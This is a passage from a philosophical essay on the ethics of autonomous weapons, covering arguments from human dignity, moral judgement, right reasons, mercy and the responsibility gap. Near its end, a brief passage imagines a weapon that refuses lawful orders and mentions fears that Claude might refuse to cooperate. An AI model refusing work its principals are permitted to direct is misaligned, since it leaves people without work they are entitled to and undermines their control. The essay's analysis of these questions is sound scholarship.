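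Church officials have held this view for years. In August 2024, the Holy See's delegation told the CCW experts that "human dignity itself depends on" proper human control over the choices AI programs make. National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (2024) reports that Archbishop Ettore Balestrero added that no set of algorithms, however complex, could replicate the human capacity for moral judgement. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV demanded human control over lethal force in his first encyclical, a letter of high authority in the Church. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) notes that both Leo and his predecessor, Francis, feared that algorithms would shield politicians and generals from the moral weight of what they do. El Diario de Sonora's *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas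 letales* (2026) reports that in October Leo opposed proposals to give AI systems legal personality, because injured people would then face an entity without a face.

Balestrero's "however complex" extends his claim to every machine that could ever be built. Catholics have a theological reason to accept this, but someone who thinks minds are physical processes may not. The Holy See also argues on technical grounds, warning in its November paper of programming errors, biased data and cyberattacks. It insists that officials must have a real opportunity to question a machine's recommendation, since supervision in name only is not control. By this standard, an officer who has five seconds to approve a strike fails the crew almost as badly as an autonomous munition would.

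### Rosert and Sauer's claim that dignity is stronger

The researchers Rosert and Sauer argue more directly than anyone else here that the moral ground is stronger than the technical one. They want a ban and agree that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, but they object to campaigners and diplomats leading with that argument. Of ten possible guiding principles that the CCW's experts listed in 2018, five concerned law and none mentioned dignity.

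They consider it unlikely, but not impossible, that engineers will one day give machines something like a commander's common sense, which would end the argument from distinction. Opponents of a ban already exploit this possibility, so campaigners end up debating machines that do not exist. Campaigners may also get less than they want, because a government that worries only about civilians can offer to keep the weapons on the high seas, or inside a marked zone with few civilians, and claim that this solves the problem.

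The argument from distinction also seems to permit a machine to kill the carrier's crew. Rosert and Sauer reject this because combatants have dignity too. They observe that even people who invoke dignity are often thinking of civilians, or of wounded or surrendering soldiers. In their view, a machine reduces any victim to a data point because it has no conception of what taking a life means. They cite the first article of Germany's constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable and, on their reading, forbids treating people as objects. More accurate sensors would not remove this objection, because the munition would still reduce the crew to data.

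They answer the objection that the crew are equally dead either way by arguing that being killed by a mindless machine strips people of the right to be recognized as human in death. They think this matters even more for the society that does the killing, because a democracy may lose touch with its humanitarian norms if no soldier has to carry the burden of having killed. They also address the objection that the CCW deals with humanitarian law, where dignity has a smaller place, replying that the debate can move to other UN bodies. They are wary of translating dignity into legal terms through the Martens clause, which appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", because this would start another legal dispute.

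Rosert and Sauer make a good case for durability. They also show that dignity has a wider scope than distinction, since it protects the crew as well as the bus passengers. But neither point establishes how important dignity is relative to other claims. Someone could accept that the crew have a claim to a human decision and still think it matters much less than the passengers' claim not to die by mistake. Rosert and Sauer call delegating the decision unacceptable "under any circumstances", but durability alone does not support a claim that absolute. Their fear about democracies is a prediction about how people behave, which evidence could support or undermine.

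Someone can object to a weapon's mistakes without approving of a weapon that makes none. A campaigner can argue from both distinction and dignity, and Rosert and Sauer say they favour using any valid argument. So their paper supports a change of emphasis more than it shows that the argument from distinction implies something false.

### Whether dignity is too vague

In The Strategy Bridge, Baker calls the dignity objection awkward. Drawing on Remy Debes's work, he notes that before about 1850 the English word "dignity" hardly ever meant an unearned worth that all humans share, and that the idea became prominent only when the Universal Declaration of Human Rights relied on it in 1948. He also found that China's written submissions to the UN experts contained essentially every objection on the ICRC's list except the dignity objection. It is harder to base a worldwide rule on a recent and mostly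 Western idea, even if it is correct.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose 2016 chapter Sharkey summarises, complains that people use dignity as another name for morality, or to voice disgust. He ties it to a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation, the right to a minimum of freedom, and the right not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends. He focuses mainly on civilians when he considers whose rights the weapons would violate, because he thinks soldiers know what war involves and may have been able to opt out, though conscripts may have had no such choice. Unpredictable weapons that only one side possesses could cause civilians enough dread to violate their rights, but people who live under remotely piloted drones can feel the same dread.

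Pop separates two meanings of dignity. If dignity is the value people have because they can govern their own choices, then killing them with an autonomous weapon violates it, but so does killing them with a rifle. If dignity is a high rank that humans hold in the order of things, then being killed by something lower might violate it. Pop objects that this leads to the absurd conclusion that a virus violates the dignity of the people it kills. She suggests that people stop using the concept in this debate until they agree on what it means.

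Her objection about the virus is less damaging than it seems, because normally nobody sends a virus. If a commander released a pack of dogs to hunt down the crew, many people would find this insulting and blame the commander, not the dogs. A defender of the argument can therefore say the wrong lies in a person's decision to use such a means. This reply is close to Sparrow's fallback and likewise depends on what people find insulting.

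Amanda Sharkey agrees that autonomous weapons are against human dignity in several senses, but she advises campaigners not to rely on the dignity argument. She gives an example of how unclear the term can be. When scientists threatened to boycott a South Korean university over weapons research, its president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity". That promise could rule out all military research, AI that replaces human control, or only illegal weapons. Sharkey thinks dignity works best alongside other arguments, and she finds the technical ones most convincing.

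Rosert and Sauer reply that the law of war is full of vague concepts, including proportionality, unnecessary suffering and even "civilian". This is a fair answer to anyone who wants a precise definition first. But lawyers can apply a vague concept when they agree on its central cases. Everyone agrees that a child asleep in the clinic is a civilian and that torture violates dignity. The two sides dispute whether an accurate munition's attack on an enemy carrier resembles torture in the relevant way, and invoking dignity does not settle that dispute.

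Baker also worries about enforcement. Armed forces will probably buy aircraft with a switch that selects either remote control or autonomous flight. When such an aircraft kills the crew of a carrier, only the person who set the switch knows whether the attack violated the crew's dignity. Baker accepts that a peeping Tom who is never caught still violates his victim's privacy, but he thinks the law of war is poorly suited to wrongs that others can't detect, because it exists almost entirely to reduce physical harm. The rule against mutilating corpses is an exception, but someone can at least find the corpse later.

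### Artillery, mines and cruise missiles

Even a precise idea of dignity would have to explain why older weapons do not violate it. Saxton asks whether soldiers killed by machine guns in the trenches of the First World War died with more dignity than soldiers who might be killed by an autonomous gun. He adds, following the political philosopher Michael Walzer, that soldiers enter a "war convention" that takes away some rights and confers others. Under this convention, compassion for an enemy is admirable but usually goes beyond what duty requires. If so, a weapon does not wrong anyone merely by lacking compassion.

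Sparrow raises an objection to his own argument by comparing autonomous weapons with cruise missiles and mines. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away is very unlikely to know who is there. When a soldier lays a mine, its victims are not only unknown but not yet determined, and the munition over the village road is more like the mine. If a soldier who uses mines or missiles can still have the right relationship with the people they kill, Sparrow cannot see why a commander who launches an autonomous weapon could not.

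A defender could answer that the older weapons are wrong too. Sparrow remarks that many people do feel uneasy about landmines and anonymous long-range killing, and that the comparison might increase their unease. This answer is consistent, but it brings the argument against autonomous weapons close to pacifism. A principle that forbids firing at people the gunner cannot identify would rule out most artillery, and with it most modern warfare, even for a side with a just cause.

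Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, the two critics to whom Sparrow replied in 2016, went further and argued that autonomous weapons could be more respectful than the alternatives. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), which they wrote with Michael Skerker, recounts the exchange. Nagel had objected to armies that attack civilians to get at enemy soldiers, and a munition that never hits civilians avoids this completely. Sparrow answered that counting only the civilians spared is a mistake, because using a weapon can fail to acknowledge the humanity of the people it does target and can add to the horror of war. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins remained unconvinced. They wrote that poison gas and napalm are evil because they cause gratuitous suffering, which autonomous weapons need not cause.

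Sparrow is right that sparing the passengers does not answer the crew's complaint. But Sparrow still needs to answer the three authors' reading of Nagel as mainly concerned with why someone becomes a target. A soldier receives respect when the enemy attacks him for something he chose to do, such as fighting, and not for his ethnicity or for being in the wrong place. A machine that attacked only people who were fighting might meet that standard. On this reading, Nagel's principle rules out indiscriminate weapons but not accurate ones.

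### What combatants owe one another

Skerker and colleagues nevertheless think Sparrow's conclusion is partly right, and they offer a new argument for it. They first ask why soldiers on opposite sides may kill each other, when killing someone normally violates a right. Their answer is the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to attack and the same liability to be attacked.

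They explain the doctrine through an implicit contract. Police can arrest a suspect without wronging him because members of a just society give up certain rights to officers who follow the rules. Similarly, each soldier gives up the right not to be a target, but only to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and in return may target them on the same terms. The authors hold that people accept these terms by volunteering as soldiers, and that the terms let both armies protect their own populations while limiting everyone's suffering.

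Skerker and colleagues argue that a soldier can give up his right not to be killed only to moral equals, who can bear duties and understand what a life is worth to the person living it. He has not given it up to everyone, so a terrorist who kills him still wrongs him. A machine cannot understand the worth of a life, they argue, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die. An officer also cannot pass his permission to kill on to the machine, just as an accountant cannot send a client's financial records to another firm because she showed them to him. On this view, an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon exceeds his permission, and every human target is illegitimate, however accurately the weapon chooses.

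This gives them an answer to the comparison with missiles. A submarine officer who launches a missile may never see its effects, but he makes the targeting decision himself. He can grapple with it, knowing that an enemy missile could kill him and his fellow citizens too. The same account explains why soldiers would have a complaint against an enemy who sent trained dogs or children to fight them.

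This answer narrows the objection. Skerker and colleagues grant that an unsophisticated autonomous weapon is only a tool, with which the officer does the killing, so their objection applies only to a weapon that is sophisticated enough to choose targets but is not a moral agent. A sceptic might doubt that such a weapon is possible, since a machine would apparently have to understand the rules of war to follow them well. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers make three kinds of mistake: they get facts wrong, as when they take a camera for a gun; they react too slowly or miss; and they misjudge what is right. A machine that made far fewer factual and practical mistakes could outperform soldiers overall without any moral understanding.

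This leaves open when a tool begins to choose. The munition over the road compares vehicles with a signature that the commander approved. If that makes it a tool, the contract does not protect the crew. If it makes the munition an agent, we need to explain why a mine is different, since a mine also responds to whoever comes along. Setting a higher threshold for what counts as choosing means the objection covers fewer existing weapons.

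The terms of the contract are open to dispute too. A soldier who thinks he may one day have to surrender could reasonably prefer an enemy machine that always honours a surrender to a frightened nineteen-year-old who sometimes does not. Skerker and colleagues would say that he cannot give up a right to a machine. But perhaps he could give it up to the enemy officer, with permission to use a machine, just as the client could have agreed to the second firm. They deny this because, in their view, the officer does not target the people whom the machine selects. Their reply therefore depends on who is doing the killing, which the contract was meant to help answer.

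Other philosophers reject the moral equality of combatants, and the authors offer their account mainly to explain why many people recoil from these weapons. They take no position on whether the objection outweighs the benefits, and one of the three does not share the feeling that being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist.

### What is left when the machine performs as well

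A munition as reliable as the one that destroyed the carrier would remove some objections based on dignity. The dread Birnbacher describes would diminish once the villagers had reason to believe that the munition would spare them. Other objections pass the equal-performance test, because accuracy does not enable the munition to recognize the crew as people or give it a place in a contract among soldiers. These objections depend on a claim about what machines understand, not how reliable they are. If someone built a machine that could value a human life, Skerker and colleagues would have to reconsider, but no count of buses and carriers would show that someone had built one.

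Even if a commander can respect the victims of an autonomous munition as much as those of a mine or a missile, Sparrow's point about what the act expresses would still stand. People might see as much contempt in the use of an accurate machine as in the use of an inaccurate one. Because the objection depends on shared attitudes, engineers could not remove it by improving the munition, but it could disappear if the public got used to such weapons, and attitudes can change faster than a treaty.

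A more modest reason might also remain. Perhaps artillery, mines and missiles all give their victims too little recognition, and soldiers should give more when they can. The commander would then have some reason to prefer a gunner who looks at this carrier and decides to fire. That reason applies to every distant weapon, autonomous or not, and it must be weighed against the lives that accuracy saves. If the gunner sometimes hit a bus and the munition never did, the commander would have to explain to the passengers' families why the carrier crew's claim to a human decision came first.

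## The case from moral judgement, right reasons and mercy

Purves and Jenkins, who disputed Sparrow's account of respect, object to autonomous weapons on other grounds. In 2015 they and the philosopher Bradley Strawser complained that most existing objections depended on defects that engineers might fix. Many also applied equally to driverless cars, which people generally welcome. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the three wanted objections with neither fault. They argued that a machine cannot exercise moral judgement, because nobody can reduce it to rules. They also argued that even a machine that always did what morality requires would not do it for the right reasons. People who find dignity too vague can still accept either claim.

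### Why rules might not be enough

In the argument about rules, as Philosophical Disquisitions sets it out, a machine could exercise moral judgement only if someone could codify that judgement as a complete list of principles, because programmers give machines step-by-step instructions. Nobody can write such a list, the argument goes, so no machine can exercise moral judgement.

The claim that nobody can fully capture moral judgement in rules comes from moral philosophy. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle the code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong. Suppose a programmer tells a munition to attack any enemy carrier more than 300 metres from a clinic. A carrier then stops to pick up injured villagers, so the programmer adds an exception for vehicles with civilians inside. The enemy responds by putting a hostage in every carrier, and the programmer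 has to revise the exception. A sensible officer can deal with each case without having listed them all beforehand. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement relies on general principles at all. He thinks the same fact can favour an action in one case and count against it in another. The fact that a carrier is driving away may be a reason to spare it if the crew are going home, but a reason to hit it if they are fetching shells.

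Purves, Jenkins and Strawser leave open what people have that machines lack. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and verdicts until they fit each other. They think a computer can have none of these, and they cite Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, who argued that no list of instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

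A machine without moral judgement would make moral mistakes. The munition might identify the carrier correctly and hit it exactly, even though a good officer would have seen that it was wrong to attack.

### A prediction about performance

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser write that, if they are right, this objection holds for future AI "into perpetuity" and in every possible world with minds and morality. But they object that the machine will decide wrongly, which is a complaint about performance. If the munition held fire whenever a good officer would, there would be no moral mistakes to object to. So the argument about codifying morality fails the equal-performance test. It is closer to the technical ground than to the moral one, but adds the claim that engineers can never succeed.

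Even if that claim is true, a machine might be the better choice, because it could make fewer mistakes of other kinds. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and often misreads the scene, and so picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. In the same example, a machine that cannot use moral reasons picks one only 5% of the time. Anyone who cares about the people wrongly killed has a strong reason to send the machine. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede some of this, so they need an argument for human judgement that does not depend on counting mistakes.

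### Machines that learn from examples

The premise about programming has become less plausible over time, because engineers do not write out the rules by which a modern image classifier or language model works. They show it many examples and adjust its internal numbers until its answers fit. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that a machine could infer moral principles from a large set of sample cases, or that engineers might one day emulate a human brain in software. Neither approach would require anyone to state the principles.

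A defender could reply that a trained model is still a program, and that its billions of numbers are a very long code. But this changes what "codify" means. McDowell was talking about principles that one person could state and another could apply mechanically, and a learning machine does not need anyone to state them. He did not show that physical processes cannot produce good moral judgements, and human brains are apparently physical processes that sometimes do. If codifying morality instead means computing the right answers, McDowell and Dancy have given no reason to think it impossible, though there may be mathematical limits on what any program can decide. Dancy's view also fits learning machines rather well, since people who make moral judgements without principles presumably learned to do so from cases.

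Learning from examples brings a different problem. Suppose engineers train the munition on past strikes that experienced officers approved or refused. If the officers mostly approved strikes at night, because the road was empty then, the model might learn that darkness makes a strike acceptable. Its decisions would match the officers' on most nights but be badly wrong on the night the villagers fled. A human trainee could ask the officers why they approved a strike. Engineers can't find the model's mistaken rule by reading the code, because nobody wrote it. This is a serious objection to relying on such a model today, but it is contingent, because testers could discover the fault and engineers could retrain the model.

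People might correct such a machine by criticising it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will certainly make some mistakes, so engineers should want them to interpret and respond properly to human expressions of blame. If this worked, the machine would learn somewhat as children do, without anyone giving it a complete moral code.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) challenges the view that machines can never be moral agents. Semler defines a moral agent roughly as something that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, and argues that it needs four capacities: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler holds that none of these requires consciousness, in the sense of inner experience. In reply to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, Semler argues that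 if the problem is that nobody can codify morality, it lies in how people program machines, and that a machine without consciousness might deliberate much as humans do instead of following a rulebook.

Semler describes moral understanding using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as explaining in your own words why an act is wrong and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. Language models can already produce text that appears to show these abilities. But Semler does not claim that any existing system has moral concepts, and admits that nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness, so this is partly speculative. The argument weakens the claim that a machine could never make moral judgements, but gives no reason to think that a current model understands what is at stake in killing someone.

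### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

For their argument about right reasons, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser suppose that the machine decides as well as a person would. They rely on the just war tradition, which concerns when and how people may fight. It requires a state that goes to war to have the right intention as well as a just cause. They extend this requirement to the individual soldier who kills, as Augustine and other Christian writers did. Reasons can change the nature of an act in ordinary life too. In an example they borrow, giving Mary flowers is generous if done to cheer her up but spiteful if done to make her boyfriend jealous.

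They then imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a neighbouring state populated mostly by that group invades his country, he eagerly joins the army and kills many of the invading soldiers. He obeys the rules of distinction and proportionality, so everyone he kills is a lawful target. Most people would still find something wrong with what he does, and would want his commander to send someone else if possible. He kills the same people a decent soldier would have killed, so the fault seems to lie in his reasons.

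A munition does not hate anyone, so the argument needs another case, that of a sociopathic soldier, which Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The sociopath takes no pleasure in hurting people, but the fact that an act would hurt someone gives him no reason to avoid it. He fights in the same just war, perhaps because he loves following orders, and he too kills only lawful targets. If sending him is also troubling, then a soldier's lack of moral motives is enough to make his killing wrong in some way, even if he has no bad motives. The munition resembles him because it dives on the carrier when an image matches a signature, and the deaths of three people give it no reason to hold back.

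Armies enlist some sociopaths because recruiters cannot always identify them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think accepting this as unavoidable differs from deciding to fight a war with large numbers of them. Buying autonomous weapons would be more like the second, because nobody has to buy them.

The step from the sociopath to the munition is less secure than the step from the racist to the sociopath. Part of our unease about the sociopath may come from expecting him to break the rules once nobody is watching, even though the example rules this out. He is also a person, and people normally feel something when they kill, whereas we don't think less of a rifle for lacking compassion. The comparison works only if the munition has taken over the soldier's job of deciding, and is not just a commander's tool for carrying out a decision.

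Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also have to explain why the same argument does not condemn driverless cars, which may sometimes have to "choose" whom to hit. They answer that people build cars for peaceful purposes and that cars would seldom make lethal decisions. Dombrovszki replies that they do not say how many lethal decisions are too many. He adds that only accidental deaths of non-combatants should count in the comparison, because combatants are legitimate targets. His second reply assumes much of what is in dispute, since Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that killing a lawful target also requires the right reasons. But they concede that perhaps no autonomous system, including a car, could meet their standard. That position is consistent, but it will put off anyone who would welcome a driverless car that halved road deaths.

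### No reasons or bad ones

Few armies consist entirely of decent soldiers. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, prefers weapons that cannot act for the wrong reason to ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Young thinks reasons alone can justify a preference for human troops only if those troops are ideal, and even then the lives that machines could preserve might decide the matter in favour of machines. Heller (2023) similarly complains that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is immune to negative emotions. He argues that no such soldier exists, because psychologists have found that bias, emotion and bodily limits distort people's decisions, especially in danger.

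Purves and Jenkins, two of the three philosophers who made the argument, have since conceded part of this. Writing with Skerker, they say the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, they argue, concern about motives would be a reason to welcome the machines.

How far this favours the machines depends on how much worse a bad reason is than no reason. As a rough illustration, score a killing 1 if it is done for the right reason, 0 if it is done for no reason, and −*k* if it is done for a bad reason. If soldiers act for the right reason in a share *p* of cases and for a bad one in the rest, their average score is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), while the machines' average is 0. The machines do better when *k* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). If soldiers act for the right reason 90% of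 the time, a bad reason would have to be more than nine times as bad as a right reason is good. If they do so 60% of the time, it would have to be more than one and a half times as bad. Young's argument therefore needs more than the observation that real soldiers are imperfect.

Nobody knows what *p* is, and it is unclear which reasons should count as right. Soldiers often fire because an officer told them to, because they are frightened, or to protect their friends. If protecting friends is a right reason, *p* may be high. If soldiers have to be thinking about the justice of the war, or about what makes this particular enemy a legitimate target, *p* may be quite low.

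In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in *Res Publica*, Simpson (2024) contends that the argument from right reasons is unsound. Simpson takes its conclusion to be that deploying the weapons is morally impermissible. But Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim only a strong pro tanto reason against deployment, so showing that deployment is sometimes permissible would not refute them. A critic has to show that the weapons' lack of right reasons does not matter morally, or that someone else supplies those reasons.

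### The commander's reasons

The commander is the obvious person to supply the right reasons. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that the machines of the near future will "inherit their goals from us" rather than choose their own. Dombrovszki argues that it is plausibly enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention, since they are responsible for what their soldiers do. He adds that a machine's likeness to the sociopath is deliberate, because armies want something that follows directions precisely. This suggests that the likeness might appeal to armies because a machine with no motives of its own cannot substitute them for the commander's, though it does not show that the likeness is harmless.

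This reply seems right at first in the case of the road to the bridge. The commander launches the munition because enemy carriers will take the bridge if nobody stops them. That reason applies to every carrier on the road tonight, whichever one the munition hits. If it is a good reason to kill the crew, the commander has killed them for a good reason.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could point to their racist soldier, who does not kill innocently even if his commander had excellent reasons for sending him. But the racist, unlike the munition, has reasons of his own in addition to the commander's. The sociopath is harder to distinguish from the munition, because he too adds nothing to the order except obedience. Whether the munition is more like the sociopath or more like a rifle depends on who does the killing, and Sparrow's two versions of the argument in *Robots and Respect* differ on the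 same question.

The commander's reasons may also stop applying before the attack, as they would if engineers blew up the bridge after launch, and the munition might attack anyway. Conscientious commanders could limit this danger by following a 2018 proposal from the philosopher Susanne Burri, which *A case for “killer robots”* reports. Burri thinks the machines need not be sophisticated moral deliberators, so long as a conscientious officer deploys them only where they can identify conditions sufficient to make killing permissible. An empty sea lane would often qualify, and a village road might qualify for twenty minutes on some nights. The objection from right reasons is much weaker where an officer can do this, but it remains stronger when a weapon searches for hours and the officer has only a general reason for wanting enemies dead.

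A commander can also have bad reasons. If a racist officer launches the munition, it will attack as he intends. Young considers the possibility that a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commander's reasons, but denies that this favours sending troops instead. Troops under the same officer might be no better, though a soldier, unlike the munition, could object.

### If machines could have reasons

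Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's argument depends on machines lacking the mental states involved in acting for a reason. On one common account, people act for a reason when a belief and a desire together lead them to act. For example, I pick up the phone because I want to talk to a friend and believe she is calling. On another account, they must also take some fact as counting in favour of the act. Skerker and colleagues hold that acting for a reason requires states like beliefs and desires, which probably require some kind of consciousness. They think machines will not have these for decades, if ever.

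Semler denies that beliefs and desires require consciousness. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport because of it, without any accompanying feeling. Semler then imagines a machine without consciousness that believes helping a stranger is right and wants to do what is right. On this view, if the machine helps the stranger, it acts for a moral reason. Both sides could agree about everything such a machine does and still disagree about whether it has reasons, so no trial on a test range would settle that question.

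If Semler is right, the objection from right reasons applies only to machines that lack the right beliefs and desires, and better sensors would not remove it. But a machine capable of having the right beliefs and desires could also have the wrong ones. It might learn to value destroyed vehicles for their own sake. Young's case for preferring machines would then no longer apply to it, because that case depends on machines being unable to act for bad reasons.

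Commanders who are unsure about the objection should still give it some weight, but less than its defenders do. It depends on at least three claims: that machines have no reasons, that each killing requires the right reasons, and that the commander's reasons are not enough. Someone who was 70% confident of each claim, and treated them as independent, would be only about 34% confident of all three. The objection is therefore less certain than the phrase "in principle" seems to suggest, though it could still matter a good deal if the wrong would be grave.

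### Declining to fire

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) argues that autonomous weapons make it impossible to revise a decision to kill, because they remove people, who can refuse to fire, from the point of attack. Suppose the carrier breaks down and one of its crew sits in the road, eating from a tin. He is unhurt and has not surrendered, so he is still a lawful target. A gunner who sees him may pity him and hold fire, and soldiers have often declined to engage an enemy even under orders. An autonomous weapon that has selected him carries out its programming.

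He accepts that combatants have no moral claim against being killed, and he does not claim that the man in the road has a right to mercy. He argues that killing can be permissible and still undesirable. Many soldiers die only because they were in the wrong place at the wrong time. Pity, empathy and mercy sometimes spare others like them, though the law and their rights do not require it. He can therefore object to the weapons while rejecting the claim that they violate combatants' dignity.

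Older weapons already leave little room for mercy. Leveringhaus considers the NATO pilots over Kosovo who dropped bombs from 15,000 feet on targets they never saw. He replies that each pilot still had to decide whether to press the button, whereas nobody makes a further decision after launching a fully autonomous weapon. The difference is real but may be small, because the pilot could hardly pity a man he could not see, and although he could refuse the mission, the commander at the bridge could also refuse to launch. If a supervisor can call off an autonomous weapon, some human agency remains. Leveringhaus admits that the chance to override may be extremely small in practice, and concludes that many accepted weapons are more troubling than people assume.

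He also makes only a modest claim for the argument. Since nobody owes the enemy soldier mercy, saving enough lives could justify giving up the chance of it. But he thinks the justification must be strong, and that those who want the weapons must provide it. His main objection to autonomous weapons at present is the technical one that they are unpredictable.

The same freedom that lets a gunner spare a lawful target also lets soldiers disobey orders to show restraint, for example by shooting a prisoner. Leveringhaus's argument is most persuasive if we compare the machine with a gunner who shows mercy, and Young and Heller would ask how common such gunners are. Pity is also uneven, since a gunner may spare a man who reminds him of his brother and kill the next one.

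### Programmed mercy

Programmers could make a munition spare some lawful targets, such as soldiers who are eating, washing or asleep. For a soldier spared this way, the result would be as good as if a gunner had taken pity on him. If mercy is measured by how many lawful targets survive, using such munitions could be more merciful than the conduct of any army so far.

But a munition following such a rule does not revise a decision to kill. It carries out the approving officer's earlier decision that men who are eating are not targets. The officer may well have been merciful, as a legislature can be when it abolishes a harsh penalty, but nobody took pity on this man. The rule would also fail to protect people in situations nobody anticipated, such as a soldier burying a friend. And an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it by posting a man with food beside every gun.

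Sparing one lawful target in twenty at random would be harder to exploit, but the choice would not depend on anything about the person spared. A model trained on cases in which soldiers held fire could take such things into account, and might recognise the burial. If mercy requires being moved by pity, a machine without feelings could only imitate it. But Semler argues that a moral agent needs only cognitive empathy, which is representing someone's feelings accurately, and not affective empathy, which is sharing them. If cognitive empathy is also enough for mercy, a machine that represented the man's fear and wanted him to live could perhaps show mercy.

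A machine closest to what Leveringhaus values would sometimes refuse a lawful order for reasons its commander had not foreseen. Armies would have little interest in buying such a machine. The fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate has already counted against Anthropic in court. An army that wanted more restraint would probably prefer a fixed rule about which soldiers to spare, because it could remove that rule in the next software update.

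## Whether the responsibility gap is a moral or a regulatory problem

Others can ask an officer why she deleted a rule that spared sleeping soldiers, but it is harder to say who should answer when a munition kills people whom nobody decided to kill. Suppose the munition over the village road dives on a bus and kills eleven passengers, even though the programmers had tested it carefully and the commander had launched it at an hour when no buses were due. The ICRC counts this responsibility gap among its objections that do not depend on technology, while Lim suspects that it is contingent. Both could be partly right, because "responsible" covers several things, including a duty to pay compensation, which a legislature can impose, and moral guilt, which it cannot impose on someone who was careful.

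### Sparrow's argument

Andreas Matthias described responsibility gaps in 2004 as a problem with machines that learn. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, credits Sparrow with the classic statement of the argument about weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under AI control that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that the machine makes no mistake. It knows that they want to surrender and kills them for a reason, perhaps to save the cost of guarding prisoners. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to charge here. He argues in three steps:

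1. An army fights justly only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills wrongly, nobody can fairly hold the programmer, the commander or the machine responsible.
3. So it is unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow gives two reasons for the first step. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing an enemy, the army treats him like vermin, and his relatives never learn who killed him or why. Prosecuting war crimes would also be pointless if investigators could not identify the people responsible. Sparrow accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to a means of fighting that typically leaves nobody responsible.

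The second step, applied to the bus, begins with the programmers, who are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the munition sometimes confuses buses with carriers, the army took on that risk when it chose to use the weapon. And if the munition learns from experience, it may do things its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers then to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

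Armed forces usually say that the commander is responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that miss, and Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He expects future weapons to choose their own targets more fully, so that a commander's orders influence but do not determine what they do. He thinks that past some point it would be unfair to punish the commander for the machine's choices.

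The last candidate for responsibility is the munition itself. Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the guilty suffer, in a way we would regret if they turned out to be innocent. Scrapping a munition does not make it suffer in this way. A machine that could suffer this way would be a moral person, so sending it to war would again risk a soldier's life, which the army had bought machines to avoid.

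Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. An army that uses such weapons is therefore unfair either to the people the weapons wrongly kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

This argument may not cover the bus. If the software misread luggage on the roof as a gun turret, the strike resembles a stray shell, and by Sparrow's standard the commander is responsible for it. He says existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons in this respect. The responsibility gap he describes therefore arises only with a machine that has something like beliefs and goals of its own but is not yet a moral agent. Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine could exist.

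### Replies that deny the gap

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) rejects the comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and nobody doubts that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a weapon to someone not competent to use it is negligent, just like giving a learner driver the car keys and staying at home. By the same reasoning, officers and politicians who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible for its unjust killings.

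This reply works best when the deployment was reckless. The commander at the bridge may have had good evidence that the munition would choose as well as a gunner would, in which case she is not much like Kony.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, grants that responsibility requires control, but argues that even a careful commander has some control. On his definition, she controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations in which she gave a certain order, and would not happen if she did not give it. She therefore controlled the broader outcome that the munition was deployed and might hit something, but not whether it hit this bus, since on a slightly different night the same order would have sent it into a carrier or into nothing at all.

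Himmelreich compares a commander who uses an autonomous weapon to a killer who has two victims and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer does not control which one dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The killer wants a death, however, whereas the commander did not want the one the weapon caused. So Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The rescue fails, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader may have done nothing blameworthy but must still explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, which Himmelreich calls being answerable. He adds that commanders can foresee well enough that mistakes will happen, because the army will have tested the weapon and told them how often it fails.

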